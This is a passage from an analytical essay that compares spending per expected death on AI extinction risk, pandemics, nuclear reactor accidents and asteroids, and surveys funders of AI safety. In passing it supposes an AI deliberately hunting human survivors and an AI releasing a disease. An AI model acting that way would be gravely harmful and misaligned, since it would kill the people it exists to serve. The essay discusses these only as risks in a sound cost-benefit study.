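Here i is in deaths per thousand people a year, 0.35 is the share of recent years with a detectable epidemic, and 0.38 is the share of epidemics large enough for the curve to cover. The area under H(i), up to the chosen limit, is the average intensity. Multiplying it by today's population gives these tolls:

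| Highest intensity allowed (deaths per thousand a year) | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- |
| 8.9 | 200,000 |
| 17.8 (highest credible estimate for 1918) | 260,000 |
| 35.6 | 320,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone dies) | 890,000 |

The calculation counts only one year of deaths for each epidemic, so it understates the toll of those that last longer. Removing the limit on severity more than triples the total, but all the added deaths come from pandemics worse than any on record. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years on average. That alone implies about 350,000 expected deaths a year. However, Glennerster and colleagues warn that the curve must become less accurate as it approaches extinction, and nobody has observed a pandemic close to that severe.

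### Simulating next year

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) tried to fill the gaps in the record with simulated epidemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a working paper for the Center for Global Development, a US think tank. Their model covers how often viruses pass from animals to people, how travellers spread them, and how quickly countries detect and treat the disease. They used it to simulate the coming year 100,000 times.

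In the simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, of whom influenza killed 1.6 million and new coronaviruses 890,000. Haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, which spread less easily, killed only another 26,000. In nine years out of ten, however, no respiratory epidemic began that killed more than about 1,400 people. Epidemics that killed over 50 million people made up 1.4% of those simulated but caused 68% of all the deaths.

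Madhav and colleagues give no range for the 2.5 million. They could calculate the error from simulating a limited number of years, but it was small compared with their doubts about the model itself, and publishing it would have suggested false precision. They regard the estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, bacterial diseases and viruses scientists have not yet identified.

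The estimate may also be too high. The model puts the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, at 0.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 47%. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament put it far lower. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance of a natural disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, and experts on biological risk gave 8.14%. Several teams started from a historical rate that implied 20% to 24%, and most forecasters lowered it because of modern medicine. Astral Codex Ten describes both groups' answers as reasonable readings of the historical data.

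If the forecasters are right, the simulation overstates large pandemics several times over. Outsiders cannot rerun it, because much of the data and code belongs to Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company where most of the team worked. The simulated death toll is clearly higher than the AI figure of 404,000. The toll from the historical curve is lower than the AI figure if the curve is capped at the worst known pandemic, but higher if it has no cap.

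### Natural and engineered pandemics

Neither model covers engineered diseases. The tournament's forecasters did, and their median answers for the period to 2100 were:

| Outcome | Cause | Superforecasters | Biological-risk experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1% of humanity dies | Natural | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| More than 1% of humanity dies | Engineered | 4% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | Natural | 1% | 0.85% |
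| More than 10% of humanity dies | Engineered | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction | Natural | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction | Engineered | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups nearly agree about natural catastrophes, for which there is some historical evidence, but their estimates of extinction from an engineered disease differ by a factor of a hundred. The figures for catastrophe and extinction come from a separate survey, in which participants gave no reasons because the organisers feared that a detailed discussion might suggest harmful ideas to someone. Only seven biological-risk experts answered the final version. The organisers had recruited some of them through groups that study existential risk, so the seven may be more worried than most experts in their field.

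The superforecasters' estimates for natural and engineered pathogens add up to a 1.8% chance of biological catastrophe, which implies at least 15 million expected deaths by 2100. Their 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe implies at least 18 million. The two risks differ much more on extinction. The combined biological estimate of about 0.012% implies one million expected deaths, or 13,000 a year, compared with 404,000 a year for AI. By these medians, about one biological catastrophe in 150 would end in extinction, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. Even a terrible disease would probably miss some remote islands and isolated tribes, while an AI might deliberately hunt the survivors, as Astral Codex Ten suggests.

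The experts' 1% estimate for extinction from an engineered disease implies 83 million expected deaths, or more than a million a year, well above the number implied by the superforecasters' AI estimate. But anyone who trusts biology experts over superforecasters should probably also trust AI experts over them, and the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 3%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would build and release such a disease. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and some thought creating them would be easier than protecting against them. Others doubted that a government would want a weapon it could not aim, when it already had bombs and bullets. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus both deadly and contagious enough.

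The experts' answers about specific attacks are hard to reconcile with their high overall estimate. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people by 2050. Superforecasters, whose extinction estimate was lower, expected about 0.19 such attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes to extinction, or that the experts had in mind routes the questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a disease. The experts might also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

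### Spending before an outbreak

Money spent before an outbreak on disease surveillance, laboratories and spare vaccine factories is the closest equivalent to asteroid surveys. Spending is much larger once an outbreak has begun, and it goes on treatment, emergency vaccine production and support for people who cannot work.

In 2021, a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies recommended at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding for preparedness. Its proposal led to the Pandemic Fund, which helps finance preparedness in poorer countries. The recommended sum is $6,000 per expected death if we use the simulation's estimate of 2.5 million deaths, or about $58,000 if we use the historical estimate of 260,000, compared with $3.7 million for NASA's planetary defence budget.

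The $15 billion is a recommended amount that excludes what countries already spend at home, so it is a poor measure of total spending. Correcting it would not close the gap, because matching NASA's rate would take about $960 billion a year on the lower death toll and more than $9 trillion on the higher one. The model already accounts for current medicine and countries' existing preparedness, so the simulated deaths are the risk that remains after both.

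Glennerster and colleagues asked what extra money would achieve, which these averages do not show. They put the expected losses from all future pandemics at $17.8 trillion in present value. At their discount rate of 4%, that equals $712 billion a year, more than the US defence budget at the time. The annual figure is still over $350 billion in their more optimistic scenarios, and it exceeds $2.1 trillion in some pessimistic ones. The total covers lost output, the future earnings that children lose when schools close, and deaths, valued at a world average of $1.3 million each.

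One proposal is to build enough vaccine capacity in advance to immunise 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. This would cost about $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would cut the time needed for vaccination by more than half. The estimated net gain over waiting until a pandemic begins is more than $500 billion, after allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

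At a 4% discount rate, the yearly $5 billion has a present value of $125 billion, so the advance investment costs about $185 billion in total. Each dollar would bring a net gain of roughly $2.70. This return is approximate because both the programme and the alternative of waiting involve further spending once a pandemic starts. But it does not depend on extreme events, since the main estimate includes no pandemic worse than the highest credible toll for 1918 and counts no benefit to future generations from avoiding extinction.

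Free riding is a weaker excuse for not preparing for pandemics than for not preparing for asteroids. A country that builds vaccine factories can protect its own people first. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by investing on its own, and that Brazil would gain $15 billion. Other countries would benefit too, because a prepared country competes less for scarce vaccines during a pandemic.

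Madhav and colleagues offer another explanation for low spending, a cycle of "panic and neglect". An outbreak attracts attention and money, but both decline once the crisis passes. Politicians get little credit for preventing an event that voters never see, and officials without estimates of pandemic risk struggle to justify spending on preparation over problems that occur every year.

### What Covid-19 shows about willingness to pay

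Americans accepted far larger costs once Covid-19 arrived. Jones, the economist who applied the value of a statistical life to AI, estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones says in an article from Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the comparison does not depend on whether the country spent the right amount on Covid-19, because it is meant to show that large sums are easy to justify when they prevent deaths.

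By the usual standard of $10 million per statistical life, sacrificing 4% of GDP was not excessive. That standard values removing a 0.3% risk of death at $30,000 per person. US output per person is below $100,000, so the sacrifice was less than $4,000 each. Americans therefore paid less than $1.4 million per life saved if it removed the whole risk, and up to $13 million if it removed only a tenth.

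The Covid-19 response is weak evidence, though, of what people will pay in advance. Much of the benefit was immediate and personal. People who stopped going to restaurants in the spring of 2020 lowered their own and their parents' chance of infection that week. Hospitals were already filling up, so they didn't need to trust a forecast for 2100 or care about strangers. The 4% was also lost output, not a budget that voters had approved. Some of that output would have been lost without any government decision, because frightened customers stayed at home.

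Spending to prevent AI extinction has few of these features. A person who pays more tax this year for AI safety gets no visible protection and may die of old age before the danger arrives, whereas the 0.3% risk from Covid-19 was already present.

The years before 2020 are a better guide to advance spending. The disease risk was real, the public was much the same, and specialists were already calling pandemics a neglected threat, yet governments did not build the vaccine capacity that would have paid for itself many times over. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that capacity for 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year would have been worth $1.3 trillion if it had been available three months sooner. This record suggests that voters may refuse to pay for protection in advance even when it is worth far more than it costs. It does not refute Jones's argument, which concerns what a reduction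 in risk is worth.

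## What is spent against nuclear accidents, and for how many expected deaths?

Accidents at nuclear power plants since 1956 work out to an average of 60 to 900 deaths a year, depending mostly on how many cancers very small doses of radiation cause. Complying with nuclear regulation in the United States costs roughly $37 million per expected death, ten times the figure for asteroids. Nuclear war is a different risk, because a power reactor can't explode like a bomb and a war would involve the deliberate use of weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

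### Counting from the record

Few people die quickly in a reactor accident. At Chernobyl in 1986, the explosion killed two workers, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Almost all the other deaths are cancers that doctors cannot tell apart from cancers with other causes, so researchers have to calculate them. They estimate the total dose in person-rem, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. They then multiply it by a risk of fatal cancer, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts at 5.8 in 10,000 per person-rem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about two million people received an average of a thousandth of a rem, which gives

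2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.00058 ≈ 1.2 deaths.

Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl grow as researchers count people farther away. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization added 5,000 in less contaminated parts of those countries. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for Green members of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

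The UN's scientific committee on radiation expects no detectable rise in cancer from the 2011 accident at Fukushima. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated that the accident would cause 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The evacuation probably killed far more people than the radiation. Officials have attributed about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the upheaval after the disaster. Many of the dead were elderly people whose care was disrupted.

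The table averages these deaths over 70 years of commercial operation, except in the last column. Because there were few reactors in the early decades, that column gives an estimate of yearly deaths for the 440 reactors in service today, based on the number of deaths per reactor per year over the roughly 20,000 years that all reactors together have run.

| Estimates used | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Deaths a year since 1956 | Deaths a year, today's fleet |
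| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most exposed people only | 4,000 | 0 | 57 | 88 |
| Three countries, plus evacuation | 9,000 | 2,300 | 161 | 249 |
| All Europe, plus evacuation | 16,000 | 2,430 | 263 | 405 |
| Highest | 60,000 | 3,400 | 906 | 1,395 |

The higher rows rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Devanney argues in *Trump's NRC Executive Order* that the model overstates the harm from a plant accident by orders of magnitude because cells repair damaged DNA. But two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear link between dose and some cancers even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

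Counting cancers cannot settle whether a safe threshold exists, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, as the NRC points out, and a few extra deaths would be undetectable in that total. The agency also cites an analysis concluding that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A threshold at that level would remove most of the deaths projected across Europe, but it would leave much of the 4,000 projected among the Chernobyl Forum's 600,000 people, most of whom received more than 1 rem.

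### Counting from engineering models

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the equipment failures and human errors that could lead to one, then combining their probabilities. US guidelines for existing plants aim for no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per reactor each year of serious damage to the core, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a large early release, meaning one that escapes before the neighbours can evacuate. If every reactor in the world just met the second guideline, the number of large releases would be

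440 × 1/100,000 = 0.0044 a year,

or one every 227 years. The average of the Chernobyl and Fukushima tolls in the table's third row is about 9,200 deaths, so the expected toll would be about 40 deaths a year. With a 1-in-a-million chance per reactor, closer to the target for new designs, it would be four.

The record of two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, which implies ten times as many deaths as the first calculation. Two events are weak evidence, and the statistical range around that rate runs from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. The first calculation's rate of 1 in 100,000 is just outside that range. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, so the record may exaggerate the danger from most reactors running now. But the guideline leaves out slower releases, which can still cause cancers and contaminate land.

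The models also give inconsistent estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations showed an accident to be 13 times as likely at one plant as at the other, and later calculations reduced the ratio to two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system at plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in practice than predicted.

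### How safe is safe enough?

Until the 1970s, US regulators required cautious designs without calculating the risk that remained. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an independent committee that advises the agency proposed numerical goals after Three Mile Island. One was a limit of two delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant producing the same amount. The world's reactors now generate about 2.7 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so the record's 405 deaths a year come to 1.5 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, just under that limit.

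The committee also proposed counting large accidents more heavily than small ones by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. An expected death toll counts one accident that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 accidents that each kill one.

Under the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The NRC translates these into yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death within a mile of the plant, and 2 in a million for fatal cancer within ten miles. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, the cancer goal allows 0.2 expected deaths a year.

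The guidelines on core damage and large releases support these goals, since engineers can estimate the chance of a damaged core more easily than the number of cancers downwind. The goals are not binding, although NRC staff noted in 2000 that they had shaped the agency's cost-benefit guidelines. The goals also leave out lost land. In NRC (1998), the staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can be a major cost of an accident.

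### The price of a rem

The NRC can require whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection of the public. For improvements beyond that level, it compares costs with benefits, which means putting a price on avoided radiation. The NRC multiplies the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200 per person-rem.

These are 2014 dollars. The NRC began with $1,000 in 1975, when published suggestions ranged from $10 to $980, and raised it to $2,000 in 1995. The original $1,000 also covered property damage outside the plant. Since 1995 the NRC has used the figure only for health effects and valued property separately.

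Suppose an upgrade halves a reactor's 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that would expose the public to five million person-rem. The upgrade avoids an average of 25 person-rem a year, worth $130,000. If the accident would also cause $200 billion of other damage, roughly the cost of Fukushima, the upgrade saves another $1 million a year on average. At a cost of $500,000 a year, the health benefits alone would not justify the upgrade, but the total benefits would be more than twice its cost.

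### What protection costs

Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared more than 500 life-saving measures in 1995. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, including radiation. Limits on radioactive emissions from nuclear plants cost $100 million or more per life-year. If a radiation-induced cancer takes 15 years of life, the NRC's current valuation works out to about $600,000 per life-year. By that measure, the limits cost more than 160 times what the agency would consider worthwhile.

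That comparison is old and concerns routine emissions more than accidents. In 2017 Ian Waddington, Philip Thomas and colleagues weighed the cost of long-term relocation after Chernobyl and Fukushima against the life expectancy it saved. They found relocation justified for only 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people moved after Chernobyl, and for none of the 160,000 moved after Fukushima.

US plants spent about $4 billion on upgrades after Fukushima, including portable pumps and generators for a plant that loses all power. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, estimated in 2017 that regulation also costs an average plant about $60 million a year in fees, paperwork and other liabilities. For the country's 54 plants, this comes to $3.2 billion a year.

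The United States has 94 of the world's 440 reactors. At the accident rate in the historical record, they account for about 87 expected deaths a year, so the annual regulatory bill of $3.2 billion comes to $37 million per expected death. At the guideline's rate, they account for about nine deaths a year, and the figure rises to $370 million. Not all of the $3.2 billion goes toward safety, and it excludes the concrete, steel and spare equipment that owners build into a plant. The ratio is also inflated because it counts only the deaths still expected with safety measures in place.

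### The case that the rules are too strict

In his May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump blamed the agency for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. Only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and other energy sources also harm people, for example through air pollution. Trump told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider both the linear model and the ALARA rule that follows from it, which requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit.

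The NRC kept the linear model in its July 2026 proposal because it found no alternative ready for use. It had rejected three petitions against the model in 2021. But it proposed to drop ALARA, arguing that inspectors and plants had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible". Many plants spend well above $5,200 to avoid a person-rem. A plant that spends $50,000 is paying $86 million per death averted.

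Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, describes the replacement, which keeps the yearly limit for workers at 5 rem and requires training above 0.1 rem and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. Below the limit, a plant could decline further protection by showing that it costs too much, for example, more than $5,200 per person-rem.

Other changes affect how the NRC judges accident risk. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies rely on earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors, and another that speeds up contested hearings. In November it announced a rule limiting its independent safety committee to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced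 Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

The NRC expects the radiation proposal to save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, about 1,800 person-rem of extra exposure a year, or one expected death, would cancel out those savings. The Environmental Protection Network objects in *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) that the agency's draft analysis lists higher exposure as a benefit but never calculates it. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at existing plants and thinks the main gain will be faster design of new, smaller reactors, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. If he is right, most of the benefit depends on whether clearer rules lead to more reactors, which the $9.5 million estimate does not measure.

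The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* defends the linear model and ALARA as the best methods available, but concedes that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition and leaves much to the judgment of the companies being regulated.

### The case for spending so much

The best argument for strict regulation is that deaths are a minor part of an accident's cost. Japan's government estimates that compensation, land cleanup and dismantling the plant at Fukushima will cost more than 20 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion. The accident's 2,430 deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, come to about $35 billion.

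The $4 billion of US upgrades shows how much this matters. Suppose they halved the chance of a large release at 100 reactors for 20 years:

| Chance of a large release before the upgrades | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted | Other damage averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 a year (guideline) | 92 | $43 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (record) | 920 | $4.3 million | $20 billion |

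At the guideline's failure rate, the upgrades cost three times the value of a statistical life for each death averted, and the other damage they avert is worth only half their cost. The two benefits total $3.3 billion, which is still less than the upgrades cost. At the failure rate in the record, the averted property damage alone is worth five times the cost. Whether the spending was excessive therefore depends less on the value assigned to a life than on whether the models or the record better estimate how often reactors fail.

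An accident can also close reactors far away. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after Fukushima, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the resulting switch to fossil fuels caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. All but the highest estimate based on the accident record put yearly deaths from the world's reactors below that number. This is a reason both to spend heavily on preventing another accident and to avoid making nuclear power so expensive that countries burn coal instead.

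## How does spending on AI risk compare, per expected death?

Governments and philanthropists are on course to commit about $1.9 billion in 2026 to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. If the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, this spending is about $4,700 per expected death, compared with $3.7 million for asteroids and $37 million for accidents at US reactors. Including what AI companies spend on their safety teams might bring the total to about $3 billion, or $7,400 per expected death.

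### Where the AI money comes from

More than half of the $1.9 billion comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion in 2026. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the original reason for these grants as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

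The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists ten smaller donors. The two largest are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy givers, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. In 2026, Longview may direct $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. Coefficient and the ten smaller donors together gave about $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

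The 2026 figure may be too high. The bulletin estimates Longview's full-year total by doubling its first-half total, and it counts some money twice when one donor gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some commitments cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Nonprofit research groups like these rely largely on such grants, so adding their budgets to the total would count the same money again.

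Governments spend much less. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) allocated £66 million ($89 million) to its AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over the three financial years to 2030, this would add about $54 million a year.

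The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress appropriated for AI research at its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) proposes an increase from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, but the stated reason is American technological dominance, not catastrophic risk. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, for the tasks the government has already given it. The totals below exclude the European Union's AI Office, which also oversees the most powerful models, because that work is hard to separate from its enforcement of other AI rules.

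By donors' own totals, philanthropy outspent the UK and US institutes by about five to one in 2025 and will outspend them by about twenty to one in 2026. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its count of philanthropy relies on individually documented grants. Those come to about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone committed in 2025. The paper also lists $150 million in other public programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Even if all of it were spent in 2026, it would raise that year's total by only 8%.

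Company spending is the least certain part. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough online estimate, puts the leading companies' safety spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025, growing by 40% to 50% a year. That figure could easily be wrong, because the same source puts philanthropy that year at $150 million to $250 million, well below what Coefficient alone committed. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If 5% of that went to safety, Anthropic alone would be spending nearly $1 billion a year on safety at that rate.

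| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | $500 million | $1.8 billion |
| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | $80 million |
| CAISI | $10 million | $11 million |
| **Narrow total** | **$600 million** | **$1.9 billion** |
| Company safety teams | $400–700 million | $560 million–$1.05 billion |
| University research | $50–100 million | $58–120 million |
| Other AI research at NIST | $45 million | $45 million |
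| **Broad total** | **$1.1–1.4 billion** | **$2.5–3.1 billion** |

The company and university figures for 2026 apply the EA Crux Project's growth rates to its 2025 estimates.

The broad total includes some work that would happen even if nobody feared a catastrophe. AI companies train their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and customers would demand much of this anyway. Philanthropic spending is also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's $43.2 million for technical AI safety in 2017 included $30 million for OpenAI, which now builds some of the most powerful models.

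Some sources still use older spending estimates. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The narrow total for 2026 is 38 times the upper figure. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used a figure of just over $100 million for 2024 and concluded from Jones's model that the United States should spend at least 3,000 times as much. That target is 150 to 800 times the 2026 level of spending.

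### The four risks side by side

The table uses the narrow and broad totals for AI risk spending in 2026, rounding the broad one to $3 billion. The expected deaths for AI include only deaths from extinction and assume today's population.

| Risk | Expected deaths a year | Annual spending | Spending per expected death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, 0.38% by 2100 | 404,000 | $1.9–3 billion | $4,700–7,400 |
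| AI, 0.12% | 128,000 | $1.9–3 billion | $15,000–23,000 |
| AI, 0.01% | 10,600 | $1.9–3 billion | $180,000–280,000 |
| Pandemics, simulation | 2.5 million | $15 billion (recommended) | $6,000 |
| Pandemics, historical record | 260,000 | $15 billion (recommended) | $58,000 |
| Asteroids | 91 | $338 million (NASA) | $3.7 million |
| US reactor accidents | 87 | $3.2 billion | $37 million |

The pandemic rows are the weakest comparison, because the $15 billion is a recommended addition to existing budgets, not actual spending. The lower death toll has some independent support. Williams reports that forecasting teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At today's population, that implies at least 250,000 expected deaths a year.

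The asteroid ratio is too low because it divides American spending by worldwide deaths. Adding a generous $193 million a year for European spending raises it to $5.8 million per expected death. The AI ratios, by contrast, are too high because they count only deaths from extinction, while AI safety work also guards against disasters that leave survivors. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction and for those disasters together imply at least 590,000 expected deaths a year, which lowers the narrow ratio to about $3,200.

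### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability is the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at which its expected deaths equal those of another risk:

break-even probability = yearly deaths from the other risk × 78 years ÷ 8.3 billion people.

| Other risk | Expected deaths a year | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 91 | 0.000086% (1 in 1.2 million) |
| Reactor accidents worldwide | 405 | 0.00038% (1 in 260,000) |
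| Pandemics, historical record | 260,000 | 0.24% (1 in 410) |
| Pandemics, simulation | 2.5 million | 2.3% (1 in 43) |

The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 4,400 times the break-even probability for asteroids and 1,000 times the one for reactors. Even an illustrative 0.01% is far above both. The highest estimate of reactor deaths, 1,395 a year, raises the reactor break-even only to 1 in 76,000. James Fodor's 0.0005% is about level with the reactor break-even and well above the asteroid one. The public's revised answer of 1 in 30 million is below every figure in the table.

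The break-even probability is much higher when AI risk is compared with pandemics. The 0.38% estimate is above the break-even based on the historical record but below the one based on the simulation, and the committed sceptics' 0.12% estimate is below both.

Spending on asteroids comes to $3.7 million per expected death. The $1.9 billion for AI would match that rate at about 510 expected deaths a year, or a 1-in-210,000 chance of extinction by 2100. If the chance is lower, AI already receives more per expected death than asteroids do. Fodor's estimate is slightly lower, and implies roughly $4.5 million per expected death.

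### Why asteroids get so much more per death

Part of the gap between AI and asteroids exists because asteroid surveys reduced the expected deaths from impacts, which were about 1,100 a year before the surveys. At that earlier toll, the $4 million a year that NASA was spending when Posner wrote comes to about $3,600 per expected death, slightly less than AI risk receives now at the 0.38% extinction estimate. Spending per expected death from asteroids has since risen about a thousandfold, mostly because the budget grew by a factor of about 85, while expected deaths fell by a factor of 12.

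AI's ratio could rise in the same way if spending keeps growing. Berger told Smith that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI might lead to around $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI risk, the narrow total would more than triple.

The averages also leave out what the money achieves. AI safety has no method as well tested as asteroid deflection, but it would need only a small effect to match it on cost per life saved. On Harris's estimate of the remaining asteroid danger, NASA's programme costs about $9.4 million per life saved. AI safety spending of $1.9 billion a year would have to save about 200 lives a year in expectation to do as well. That means removing one part in 2,000 of the danger if the risk of extinction is 0.38%, or about one part in 50 if it is 0.01%. Nobody has measured whether current work reduces the risk by that much.

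AI safety spending compares much less favorably with spending on global health. The charities GiveWell recommends save a life for about $5,000, according to a reply to Impatient_Longtermist. At that price, $1.9 billion would save 380,000 people a year. To save as many, AI safety spending would have to remove 94% of a 0.38% risk. Even removing all of a 0.12% risk would save fewer. The comparison leaves out people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and the charities might not be able to save lives at the same price with another $1.9 billion. Coefficient funds both causes and, according to The Next Web, is giving about $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026, roughly what it commits to AI safety.

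### What the next dollar buys

More money might not do much immediately, because funders need people to choose the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new employee is expected to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient doesn't fill such a job, according to the post, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

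A commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use. The commenter added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor, distributes millions with part-time evaluators who study applicants for a month or two. Coefficient replied that some of these uses would be worthwhile but fall below its standard, that its staff had not had time to reassess every group, and that many groups wanted money from other sources to avoid depending on a single funder. If so, an extra dollar from an independent donor may achieve more than one from Coefficient's main backers, although both would change the average by the same amount.

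### Which rankings survive a tenfold error

Every input in the cross-risk table could be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large in a death toll or budget changes the spending per expected death tenfold, and two such errors change it a hundredfold if they push the result in the same direction. The next table shows each risk's spending per expected death as a multiple of AI's, using the narrow total.

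| Compared with AI | AI at 0.38% | AI at 0.12% | AI at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reactor accidents | 7,800 | 2,500 | 210 |
| Asteroids | 790 | 250 | 21 |
| Pandemics, historical record | 12 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Pandemics, simulation | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Society spends more per expected death on asteroids than on AI at all three probabilities, and this would remain true after any single tenfold error. At 0.12% and 0.38%, it would remain true after two such errors. The gap is larger for reactor accidents, where spending per expected death would still exceed AI's after two tenfold errors at 0.01% and three at the higher probabilities. Using the broad total for AI spending reduces all these ratios by about a third but doesn't change the results for asteroids or reactors.

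Whether AI or pandemics receive more spending per expected death depends on which death toll and which AI estimate one accepts. Reactor accidents receive ten times as much per expected death as asteroids, so one tenfold error could erase that difference too.

However, a factor of ten is too narrow a range for the probability of AI extinction, because published estimates below one percent differ by a factor of more than a thousand. At the lowest estimates, AI risk no longer receives less funding per expected death than the risk it is compared with.

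### How the forecasters would divide the money

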